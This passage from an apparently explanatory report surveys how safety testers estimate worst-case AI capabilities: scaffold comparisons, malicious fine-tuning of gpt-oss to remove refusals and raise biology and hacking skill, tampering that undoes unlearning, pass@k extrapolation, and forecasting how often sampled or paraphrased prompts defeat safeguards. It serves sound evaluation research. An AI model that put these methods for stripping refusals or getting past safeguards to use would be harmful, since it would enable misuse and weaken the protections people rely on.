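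METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in both Triframe and Codex. It then used a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to show how far a result depends on chance. Claude Code outperformed ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex outperformed Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

A researcher looked for ways the comparison might have been unfair to the commercial products. On tasks where Claude Code or Codex did much worse, the researcher read the transcripts and found that the grader had rejected some correct answers for extra spaces or line breaks. Those runs were rescored. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code also seemed likely to benefit from more tokens, so METR raised the token budget from 8 million to 32 million, but the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

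Some remaining failures would probably count as spurious under the 2024 guidelines. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, even though there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes used up a limited number of queries on a script that did not print the answers. METR thought small changes, such as prompting the agents not to give up early, might bring moderate improvements. A person also normally checks these products' work, but in METR's tests the agents worked alone.

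A poorly matched scaffold, however, can greatly reduce a model's score. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of less than an hour with Codex and 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own scaffold, although the two sets of tasks were not identical. Together with the fourfold range that Riegler and colleagues cite, these results suggest that the largest gains come from removing obstacles, and that switching between two well-made scaffolds may then add little. The best scaffold still varies by model. In preliminary measurements by METR, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so a tester who uses one scaffold for every model will underestimate some of them.

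### Offering prizes to outside teams

A single group of testers tends to keep trying the kinds of improvement it already knows. *Evaluating AI Cyber Capabilities with Crowdsourced Elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes how Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, invited outsiders to look for improvements. Palisade added tracks for AI teams to two hacking competitions, one with about 400 teams and the other with about 8,000. In these "capture the flag" contests, competitors break into practice systems to find hidden strings of text, so success is easy to verify. AI teams reached the top 5% in the smaller contest and the top 10% in the larger one, and their prizes totaled $7,500.

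That costs far less than months of work by an in-house team. The competitors also had a reason to find the best procedure, while a developer that tests its own model may prefer a low score. But the rankings compare AI teams with human teams, so they don't by themselves show how much better the outsiders did than Palisade's own staff could have done with the same models. The best of many entries also scores well partly by luck, so a tester who wants a reliable estimate should rerun the winning scaffold on new tasks.

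Open contests suit hacking because organisers can provide harmless practice targets and competitors can use public models. A developer could hardly invite the public to get the best performance from an unreleased helpful-only model on biological weapons tasks. It could run a closed contest among vetted teams instead, but with fewer competitors, it would be less likely that one of them finds an approach the developer missed.

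## What does training a model for maximum performance add?

Unlike prompts, tools and scaffolds, fine-tuning changes a model's weights. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough skill and computing power can retrain the model, so fine-tuning belongs in B, the set of procedures available to the reference user. Developers of open-weight models have often tested only the version they release, for example by measuring how often it refuses unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a determined attacker can retrain a model to stop refusing, or to become better at causing harm.

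The study by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI is the clearest example of a test procedure built for the worst case. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the researchers tried to make the model as capable as they could at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking. They left out AI self-improvement, the third kind of risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from the danger level and that a little more training would not change this.

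### The adversary and the training

Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, specialist training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This adversary could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, and anyone who could would have little need for OpenAI's weights.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader rewards the successful attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make similar attempts more likely. The team used the same training software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. Few real adversaries have anything as good, so the test probably used better training software than its reference user would have.

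The team trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests and to become more capable in biology and hacking, a process they call malicious fine-tuning. To end refusals, they rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general ability on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. For biology, they trained the model to search the web while reasoning and gave it expert data from the field. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with a command line and a web browser. They did not release the resulting models.

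The team kept the final tests separate from the training data. It trained the hacking model on high-school, college and uncategorised challenges, and used Cybench, a public benchmark, to decide when to stop. The final tests were professional-level challenges and five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to chain several steps together. The team also blocked websites that contained solutions. The main biology tests were four benchmarks covering long written questions about biological threats, practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, and troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

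For comparison, the team tested three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its safety framework for models that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. The biology tests used a helpful-only version of o3. The hacking tests used the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

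### What the training changed

Training raised biology scores substantially. On the long written questions, the released model scored 0% because it always refused, while the retrained model passed the expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the model no longer refusing and to the addition of browsing.

The model remained weaker at troubleshooting. On ProtocolQA, which asks for the error in a published laboratory procedure, it stayed below the expert baseline of 54%, even though the team had added training data aimed at that skill. The team also tried using more computation on two of the biology tests, by having many copies of the model answer each question and taking the most popular answer, but the scores did not improve.

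The retrained model beat o3 by one point on the test of practical knowledge and scored lower on the other three main biology tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

Retraining barely changed the model's hacking scores. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the gain on professional challenges was within the margin of error, and the retrained model scored 3 percentage points below o3. Removing refusals and adding browsing had both helped in biology but made little difference here. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, and the retrained model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time. Browsing helped it make progress on a task only 4% of the time.

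The team then trained the model to imitate successful runs by a precursor of o3, and built a scaffold in which the model proposed several actions at each step and chose the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

No model solved any of the five cyber ranges without hints. Wallace and colleagues report some successes with hints, but a caption in OpenAI's model card says that no model solved any scenario "unaided or with hints".

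The team also fitted a curve to the results of repeated attempts and extrapolated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code in private, but would risk detection on a live system.

### How much the study can support

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in biology or hacking, and the company published the weights. Wallace said the aim was to estimate a rough "upper bound" on the possible harms, Infosecurity Magazine reported. OpenAI also refers to "upper-bound capabilities" in the biology part of its model card. But in the hacking part, it says the scores are probably lower bounds, because better scaffolds or elicitation could raise them substantially. The same is probably true of the biology scores,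 because in both fields the study only searched harder than usual for the model's best performance.

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may have fallen short of the model's maximum performance. Their training data was limited and had gaps. For example, it contained no previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. Their scaffolds were simple, and other researchers had obtained better hacking results with scaffolds that divide work among several agents. Many harmful capabilities also depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, and OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the model's original training data, but an adversary might add that knowledge back.

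The evidence on that last possibility is mixed. OpenAI's o4-mini had about twice as much biology-related training data as gpt-oss, but after the same training against refusals, the two models did about equally well on the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues took this as a sign that restoring the data might not bring quick gains, though they did not test this. But in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, researchers fine-tuned Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences, on the kind of data its developers had filtered out, and its predictions on unseen examples improved. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes related work in which harmful knowledge seemed to persist in such models despite filtering.

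The small gain in hacking is especially hard to interpret. Wallace and colleagues attribute it to the extensive training in general agent skills that gpt-oss had already received. But they also report that the model often managed its time badly, misused its tools, and gave up early and guessed. Some of these habits might count as spurious failures under the METR guidelines. The additional training did not fix these problems, and a scaffold that tracked the remaining time might have helped. So the small gain could mean either that the model was near its limit or that this training was a poor way to improve it.

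The comparisons were also uneven because the team did not give the rival open-weight models malicious fine-tuning or the same tools as gpt-oss, and so underestimated what those models could do. This strengthens the team's conclusion that gpt-oss added little to the dangers of models already available, since retrained rivals would probably have scored higher. But it has no bearing on how dangerous gpt-oss is in absolute terms.

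The comparison with o3 matters more for that question, and it depended heavily on one benchmark. In a review of the study's methods, METR (2025) pointed out that o3 had already beaten expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. It therefore asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA and for training data closer to it. OpenAI made both changes and added a new troubleshooting test, on which every model also fell short of the experts.

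OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High in biology in advance, but did not disclose them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far below the threshold the retrained model was, or whether a modest elicitation gap would have changed the decision. METR made 17 recommendations, limited to changes OpenAI could make in 14 business days, and OpenAI reported adopting nine.

### What a small budget buys

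The reference user can also have a much smaller budget than a million-dollar adversary. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked what an attacker could do with eight hours on a single advanced graphics processor, which they priced at less than $36. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, and allowed no help from people or stronger models. The attacker could give the model more attempts, allow more steps per attempt, have it rewrite its own prompt after each failure, have it redesign its scaffold, or train it on its own successes.

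On 36 test challenges from a high-school hacking contest, the model initially solved 58% in a single attempt. The best method within the budget raised the score to over 81%. Part of that gain came from allowing several attempts. An attacker can retry freely when analysing a program on a private computer, but not against a login page that locks the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend assessing the two situations separately.

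At this budget, rewriting the prompt worked better than training, but training still helped with very little data. The team fine-tuned the model on 33 successful runs from a separate set of challenges. After five passes through these examples, the fine-tuned model beat the original on the test set, both with one attempt and with many. After ten passes, its attempts had become more alike, and its success rate over many attempts fell. An evaluator who picks the version with the best single-attempt score may therefore miss the one that does best over many attempts.

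The two studies got different results because their models started from different baselines. An assumed budget more than 27,000 times larger produced almost no gain in hacking for gpt-oss, which OpenAI had already put through extensive reinforcement learning on agent tasks and whose baseline score already allowed 12 attempts per challenge. Wei and colleagues started from a less thoroughly trained model with a single attempt on easier challenges, which left more room for improvement on a small budget. How much an adversary gains by spending money on training therefore depends on how much of this work the developer has already done, and testers cannot assume that a percentage gain measured on one model will apply to another.

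### Using changes to the weights to anticipate other attacks

Fine-tuning may also be useful for testing a closed model, whose users can change only the prompt. Testers can't try every prompt, and attackers will invent new ones after release. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) borrowed an idea from engineering, where designers test a building under greater loads than it will have to bear. They asked whether changing a model's weights or internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) could reveal at least as much ability as the best prompt attack.

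They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and applied eight methods for making it "unlearn" hazardous biology. This gave them 65 versions, including one that other researchers had published. They then attacked the versions with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. The scores below come from a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives about 25%.

| Version of the model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
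|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing unlearned | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Unlearned with RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Unlearned with ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Unlearned with representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Unlearned with TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Fine-tuning for at most 16 steps recovered most of the knowledge in the version treated with representation rerouting, whereas a tester who used only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. TAR was the only method that resisted this fine-tuning, and Che and colleagues discount that result because TAR had badly damaged the model's general ability.

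The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. The UK's AI Security Institute then supplied prompt attacks that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60. On this evidence, a fine-tuned score is a fairly cautious estimate of W for a customer who can only write prompts, even though fine-tuning lies outside that customer's B. The score would still have been too low for five of the 65 versions, so it is not a guaranteed upper bound.

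A more serious limitation is that the result for the 65 versions concerns recovering knowledge that someone had tried to suppress, so it may not apply when a model simply uses its abilities poorly. On the original model, which had unlearned nothing, the best prompt attack added five points and tampering added one (first row of the table). The 65 versions also all come from one small model, so they are far from independent.

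Tampering results can still improve a forecast. When Che and colleagues predicted the success of the strongest prompt attack from four other attacks, their predictions correlated with the actual results at 0.77 using prompt attacks alone and 0.83 with tampering attacks included. Milder changes, such as fine-tuning on harmless text, tracked the success of prompt attacks most closely, while fine-tuning on biology papers gave more cautious estimates.

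### Open-weight releases in 2026

The approach has since entered guidance for developers. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They say such tests give "tighter upper bounds" on what an attacker could extract. Like Redwood Research's bound, these bounds hold only if the testers are at least as capable as the attackers.

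The framework distinguishes ordinary users, who never change the weights, from skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own. Tse and colleagues point out that these groups do not act separately, since a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. For an open-weight model, a novice's B may therefore include the results of training that no novice could afford, so a test that leaves out expensive fine-tuning can underestimate what novices will be able to do. OpenAI's study covered only part of this risk. METR notes that the study's threat model did not include a biology start-up heavily retraining gpt-oss and publishing the new weights.

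Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages, starting with vetted security partners who tested it in controlled settings. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release leaves time for retraining experiments while the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

*TamperBench* (2026) aims to make these experiments comparable by collecting attacks and defences in one test suite. It measures both a model's willingness to comply and its general ability after an attack. Both matter for the worst case, because a model that no longer refuses but is incoherent is of little use to a criminal. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues that defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues, so a tester who stops early may overrate a defence that an attacker would defeat by training for longer.

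Specialised training can also lower a score. In August 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model that refuses far fewer requests from security researchers. The Next Web reports that it did worse than the original model at finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to shorter and less detailed write-ups. A tester looking for the worst case therefore needs to test the original model too.

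Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that both GPT-5.6 models reached High for hacking. In 2025, OpenAI could support its decision on gpt-oss by showing that the retrained model did no better than a leading closed model that was still below High. Now that leading closed models have passed that threshold, a developer can't use the same argument, because an open-weight model that trails them by several months might also be above it. Wallace and colleagues foresaw a different weakness in comparing a new model with existing open-weight models. Even if each release adds only a little, a series of them can reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step.

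## What do repeated attempts reveal, and how far can they be extrapolated?

A tester who cannot retrain a model, or has already done so, can still run it on each task many times. Language models generate text partly at random, so two attempts at the same task can differ in approach and outcome, and a model that usually fails may occasionally succeed.

Many attempts can also reveal some of what further training would bring out. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports the results of three rounds of self-improvement on Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model. On the KK reasoning benchmark, the share of problems it solved in a single attempt rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. The training mostly made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally.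 A tester who gave the original model 32 attempts would have seen this ability without any training, although other models and other kinds of training may behave differently.

### Estimating pass@k

Evaluators call the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts pass@k. Suppose the model solves task i with probability p_i on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It then fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p_i)^k, so

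pass@k = the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k over all the tasks.

Making k attempts and keeping any success counts as a procedure, so if the reference user could carry it out, pass@k is a lower bound on W, the worst-case capability.

The tester doesn't know p_i and has only a record of n runs with c successes. The obvious method, putting c/n into the formula in place of p_i, underestimates pass@k on average, which is the wrong direction to err in a safety test. With 2 successes in 10 runs, it gives a pass@5 of 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The bias arises because the curve (1 − p)^k bends upwards, so underestimating p raises the predicted failure rate more than overestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

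The standard estimator avoids the problem by counting groups of runs. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Of these groups, C(n − c, k) contain only failures. The estimate for the task is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

In the example, there are 252 ways to choose five runs out of ten, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The estimator is unbiased because, before the tester carries out the runs, every group of k runs has a (1 − p_i)^k chance of containing only failures. The expected share of groups with only failures is therefore also (1 − p_i)^k.

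The estimator works only if n is at least k, and it is noisy when the two are close. If n equals k, there is only one group of k runs, so the estimate for each task is either 0% or 100%. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends that n be at least two to four times k. To estimate pass@100, a tester would therefore run each task 200 to 400 times, which is practical for short coding questions but rarely for tasks that take an agent hours.

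### What a row of failures leaves open

Suppose a model fails a task 30 times out of 30. The highest success rate that is compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the p for which 30 failures in a row would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%.

A user with 100 attempts would have a more than 99.99% chance of succeeding if the true success rate were 9.5%, but would never succeed if it were zero. We can therefore infer almost nothing from thirty failures about what would happen in 100 attempts.

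Less extreme rates can mislead a tester too. If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, a tester who runs it 30 times has a 74% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

The same calculation gives the number of runs a tester would need. To show with 95% confidence that a user with k attempts has at most a probability q of succeeding, the tester has to see n failures and no success, where

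n = k × ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q).

For k = 100 and q = 10%, n is about 2,850. The tester needs about 28 times as many attempts as the attacker, on every task of interest, to support even this modest claim. That is too expensive for most agent tasks, so evaluators have looked for ways to predict success at large k from a few runs.

### Why the average improves slowly

On a single task, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, k. On whole benchmarks, researchers had found a much slower improvement, close to a power law, in which each tenfold increase in k divides the average failure rate by roughly the same factor. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both can be true.

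The reason is that tasks differ in difficulty. In the invented example below, the model solves one task in 50% of attempts, another in 5% and a third in 0.5%.

| Attempts | Failure, 50% task | Failure, 5% task | Failure, 0.5% task | Average failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 99.5% | 82% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 60% | 95% | 52% |
| 100 | about 0% | 0.6% | 61% | 20% |
| 1,000 | about 0% | about 0% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

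After ten attempts, the easiest task adds almost nothing to the average failure rate, and after 100, nearly all the remaining failure comes from the hardest task. As the number of attempts, k, grows, the average depends on increasingly hard tasks. If the benchmark has enough of these in the right proportions, the average failure rate follows a power law, although no single task's failure rate does. For example, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99.

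Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average chance that k independent attempts all fail follows a power law, proportional to k^(−γ), when the density of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(γ − 1) near zero. Under mild conditions, this power law arises only when the density has that form near zero. They checked the explanation on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that researchers had repeatedly put to commercial models, changing the wording each time. On each problem and request, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts.

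One model's safeguards, those of Llama 3 8B, failed faster under attack than any power law would predict. Schaeffer and colleagues found that attackers could get past them on every request within the available attempts, so no group of very hard requests slowed the rise in the average success rate.

A tester cannot assume that a new model's success rate will rise with repeated attempts as steeply as an older model's did. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found a power law in the number of attempts on the programming benchmark HumanEval, but the slope became steeper as training compute increased, so repeated attempts helped the more heavily trained models more.

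### Predicting many attempts from few

The simplest forecasting method plots success against the number of attempts, k, on logarithmic scales, fits a straight line and extends it. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) list several faults in this method. The points all come from the same runs, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The data may not follow a power law, or may follow one only at larger values of k than the tester has reached. In their tests, the extended lines often predicted success rates above 100%.

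The last fault can be serious even with perfect data. Suppose the true failure rate after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. The first term dominates at small k and the second at large k. Failure is 100% at one attempt and 17% at ten, and a straight line through these two points on log-log axes predicts 0.5% at 1,000 attempts, when the true rate is 5%.

Kazdan and colleagues instead model how difficulty varies between tasks. They assume that the success rates p_i follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. They choose the values of α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most likely, which lets a task with no successes contribute without forcing its success rate to be zero. The predicted failure rate at k attempts is then

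B(α, β + k) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function, a standard mathematical function.

They also change how the tester divides attempts among tasks. Success at large k depends almost entirely on the hardest tasks, so it matters little whether an easy task has a success rate of 25% or 75%. Their method always gives the next attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest attempts.

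To test the forecasts, they used existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in mathematics, programming and harmful requests. They gave each method a small part of the record, typically 1 to 100 attempts per problem, and compared its predictions for up to 1,000 attempts with the full record. Their method was the most accurate across models and datasets. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test in a safety setting, where predictions of success at 1,000 attempts based on only 100 had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the naive formula.

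These results are good, but Kazdan and colleagues point out that the forecast can stay wrong no matter how many runs the tester adds, because real success rates may not follow a beta distribution. Their records also stopped at 10,000 attempts, so they could not check forecasts beyond that, and a developer with hundreds of millions of users may need to predict several orders of magnitude further.

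### What n runs cannot determine

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, September 2026) proves that choosing a better curve cannot fully solve the extrapolation problem. If a tester runs every task n times, the results do not in general determine pass@k for any k above n, even with an unlimited number of tasks.

Suppose a model attempts each task in a very large set once and solves half of them. It might have a 50% chance of solving each task, in which case pass@10 is 99.9%, or it might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the others, in which case pass@10 is 50%. Both possibilities produce the same data, however many tasks are added. Running each task a second time would distinguish them, because in the second case the two runs would always agree.

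More runs per task rule out more distributions of success rates, but different distributions can still fit the same results. For example, if each task is run three times, equal shares of the tasks might show zero, one, two and three successes. Success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 would give this result, but so would success rates of about 21% for half the tasks and 79% for the other half. With 20 attempts per task, the average chance that every attempt fails is 4.8% for the first distribution and 0.4% for the second. With 50 attempts, it is 2% for the first and less than 0.001% for the second. Singh and Singh construct a similar pair for 64 runs.

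When (1 − p)^k is multiplied out, it contains every power of p up to p^k. The results of n runs give the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n over the tasks, but not the averages of higher powers. These are enough for the formula if k is at most n, but if k is larger, the tester has to fill in the missing averages by assuming a beta distribution or a power law.

There are exceptions, such as when a model fails every run on an unlimited supply of tasks. Its success rate must then be zero on all but a negligible share of them, so pass@k is zero for every k. The theorem also applies only to pooled results from tasks drawn at random. On a fixed list of tasks, the tester can in principle learn each p_i separately, but only by running each task many more times.

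Singh and Singh then measured how much the limit matters in practice. They used four sets of results from Meta's Llama 3 models, each with 10,000 recorded runs per problem, and calculated what a tester could conclude about 1,000 attempts from an unlimited number of similar problems but only 16 or 64 runs of each. The table shows their failure rates converted to pass@1000. The last column is the highest failure rate compatible with 16 runs divided by the lowest.

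| Model and benchmark | pass@1000 from the full record | Range from 16 runs | Range from 64 runs | Ratio of failure rates, 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, competition mathematics | 93.3% | 83.2% to 99.9% | 93.2% to 93.4% | 183 |
| 70B, competition mathematics | 96.9% | 92.5% to 99.997% | 96.8% to 96.9% | 2,612 |
| 70B, school mathematics | 99.8% | 99.5% to 99.8% | 99.8% | 2.2 |
| 70B, competitive programming | 28.7% | 22.5% to 49.7% | 28.7% | 1.5 |

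The ratio that Singh and Singh emphasise is not the best guide to danger. It is largest in a case where the model solves at least 92% of the problems whatever the true figure is, and smallest in competitive programming, where the tester could not tell whether the model would solve under a quarter of the problems or almost half. The uncertainty in competitive programming is a much bigger problem for a decision about a dangerous capability.

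With 64 runs the ranges nearly close, but Singh and Singh warn against relying on this. In the school mathematics set, nearly all the remaining failure came from one problem with a success rate of 13 in 10,000. The model solved every other problem more than 20% of the time, so the hard one was easy to isolate. In an artificial set of 128 tasks, they kept the nine hardest tasks unchanged and altered only the success rates of the easy ones. This changed the relative width of the range by a factor of 28 at 16 runs and by a factor of more than 10^16 at 64. A tester therefore can't judge from a few summary figures whether an extrapolation is safe.

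They also fitted the beta model to 64 runs per problem on the same four sets. For this comparison they adjusted the records slightly to give problems with no successes in 10,000 runs a small chance of success. On school mathematics, the beta model predicted a failure rate of 0.001% at 1,000 attempts, while the record implied about 0.2%, an error of more than 85-fold even at the low end of the plausible range. On the other three sets it predicted too high a failure rate. But measured as success rates, all four forecasts were within about four percentage points of the central estimate. The largest error was on competitive programming, with a forecast of 28% against 32% from the record. The beta model is thus a reasonable working forecast, but it understated what the tested model could do on three of the four sets.

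### A guaranteed range

Singh and Singh also offer a range for pass@k that needs no assumption about how difficulty varies. The tester counts the tasks that the model failed in all n runs, and calculates a 95% confidence interval from a to b for the share of such tasks in the wider population. For any k of at least n,

a^(k/n) ≤ failure at k ≤ b.

The upper limit holds because extra attempts cannot turn a solved task into an unsolved one. The lower limit is reached when all tasks are equally hard, because repeated attempts then reduce the failure rate as fast as possible. By Jensen's inequality, any variation in difficulty leaves a higher failure rate.

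Suppose a model fails 60 of 100 tasks in all 16 runs. The confidence interval for the share of unsolved tasks is about 49.7% to 69.7%. Since 160 attempts is 10 times as many, the lower bound on the failure rate at 160 attempts is 0.497^10, or about 0.09%. The upper bound remains 69.7%, so pass@160 lies between about 30% and 99.9%.

Both extremes could occur. If the model can never solve the 60 unsolved tasks, more attempts will not help. If every task is equally hard, the model has about a 3% chance of solving each one per attempt and will solve nearly all of them in 160 attempts. A tester who reported only the 40% success rate would hide this difference, even though sixteen runs of 100 tasks look like a substantial experiment.

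Singh and Singh call the range deliberately coarse because it uses only the tasks with no successes. A tester can narrow it by using the success counts from all tasks, or by assuming a beta distribution and stating that assumption. Making more runs is more reliable. Since 1,000 runs of every task would be impractical, it makes sense to concentrate them on the few unsolved tasks that would be most dangerous if the model could do them. This gives direct evidence about large k for those tasks, but the results no longer describe the average over the benchmark.

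The limit applies to several published results. In general, METR's six runs per task determine nothing about a seventh attempt, let alone a hundredth. OpenAI's figure of 367 attempts for gpt-oss came from a fitted curve, so it depends on the curve's shape.

### The worst prompt among many

Attackers also vary what they ask, and some wordings work far better than others. A developer may test 1,000 prompts before release and then receive millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use the best of a small number of prompts to predict how effective the best of a large number will be.

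They define a prompt's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour of interest. This probability can be far too small to produce a visible success, but for a particular answer the tester can calculate it directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. Jones and colleagues convert it into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. The statistics of extreme values suggest that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line at the high end. This is the pattern of a Gumbel distribution, so they call their forecast the Gumbel-tail method. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

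In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −log p by a constant factor, where p is the best prompt's success probability. Suppose the best of 100 prompts succeeds one time in a million, and the best of 1,000 succeeds one time in ten thousand. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. It should then be about 2.7 at 10,000 prompts and about 1.8 at 100,000, where the best prompt would succeed roughly one time in 60. A tester who had seen only failures could therefore predict that a larger set would contain a prompt that works often enough to be useful.

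Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking how to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the prompts. For two Claude models and their base versions, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They compared the results with a simpler method that assumes scores are normally distributed.

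The Gumbel-tail forecast came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but its misses could be large. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the simpler method. It is clearly better for safety purposes, but it still underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, which would give false reassurance. The simpler method did so in 72% of cases.

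Most of these figures refer to the probability of one exact harmful sentence, since that takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled complete answers and checked them for a key word. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted whether any prompt would work more than half the time.

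The forecast assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries adapt to what the model does. Someone who uses a partial answer to improve the next prompt may find one that random sampling would almost never produce. The method is therefore better at estimating the best result of many independent users than that of one persistent expert. It also mainly measures how often safeguards fail. A tester with a helpful-only model could use the same mathematics to look for the prompt that elicits its best work, but Jones and colleagues did not test this.

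### Estimating rare successes directly

A tester can try to measure a very small probability with fewer runs instead of extrapolating to it. Several groups worked on this in 2026, mostly for harmful or unwanted outputs. Their main tool is importance sampling. The tester alters the model so that the rare event happens often, collects examples, and then corrects for the alteration by weighting each example by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered model.

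Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model. A tester who samples that model 500 times will probably not see the event. If the altered model produces it in 10% of answers, 500 samples from that model will contain about 50 examples. Each example is on average 1,000 times less likely under the original model, so the estimated probability under the original model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

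In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make the altered model by shifting the original's internal activations towards unsafe answers. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. They also found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took its most likely answer, but to 74% at least once when they sampled 10,000 answers per request. They used no special tricks and only repeated the same requests.

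Small changes in wording mattered just as much. When Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, the probability of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about 1 in 10 million to 28%. An accurate estimate for one wording can be far off for another, so testers need to vary the prompt as well as repeat it.

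In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) changed the model's weights instead of its activations, which let them search for a suitable altered model without already having examples of the event. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one family of events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the extra training. They used models with only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking estimates of such rare events takes an enormous number of samples.

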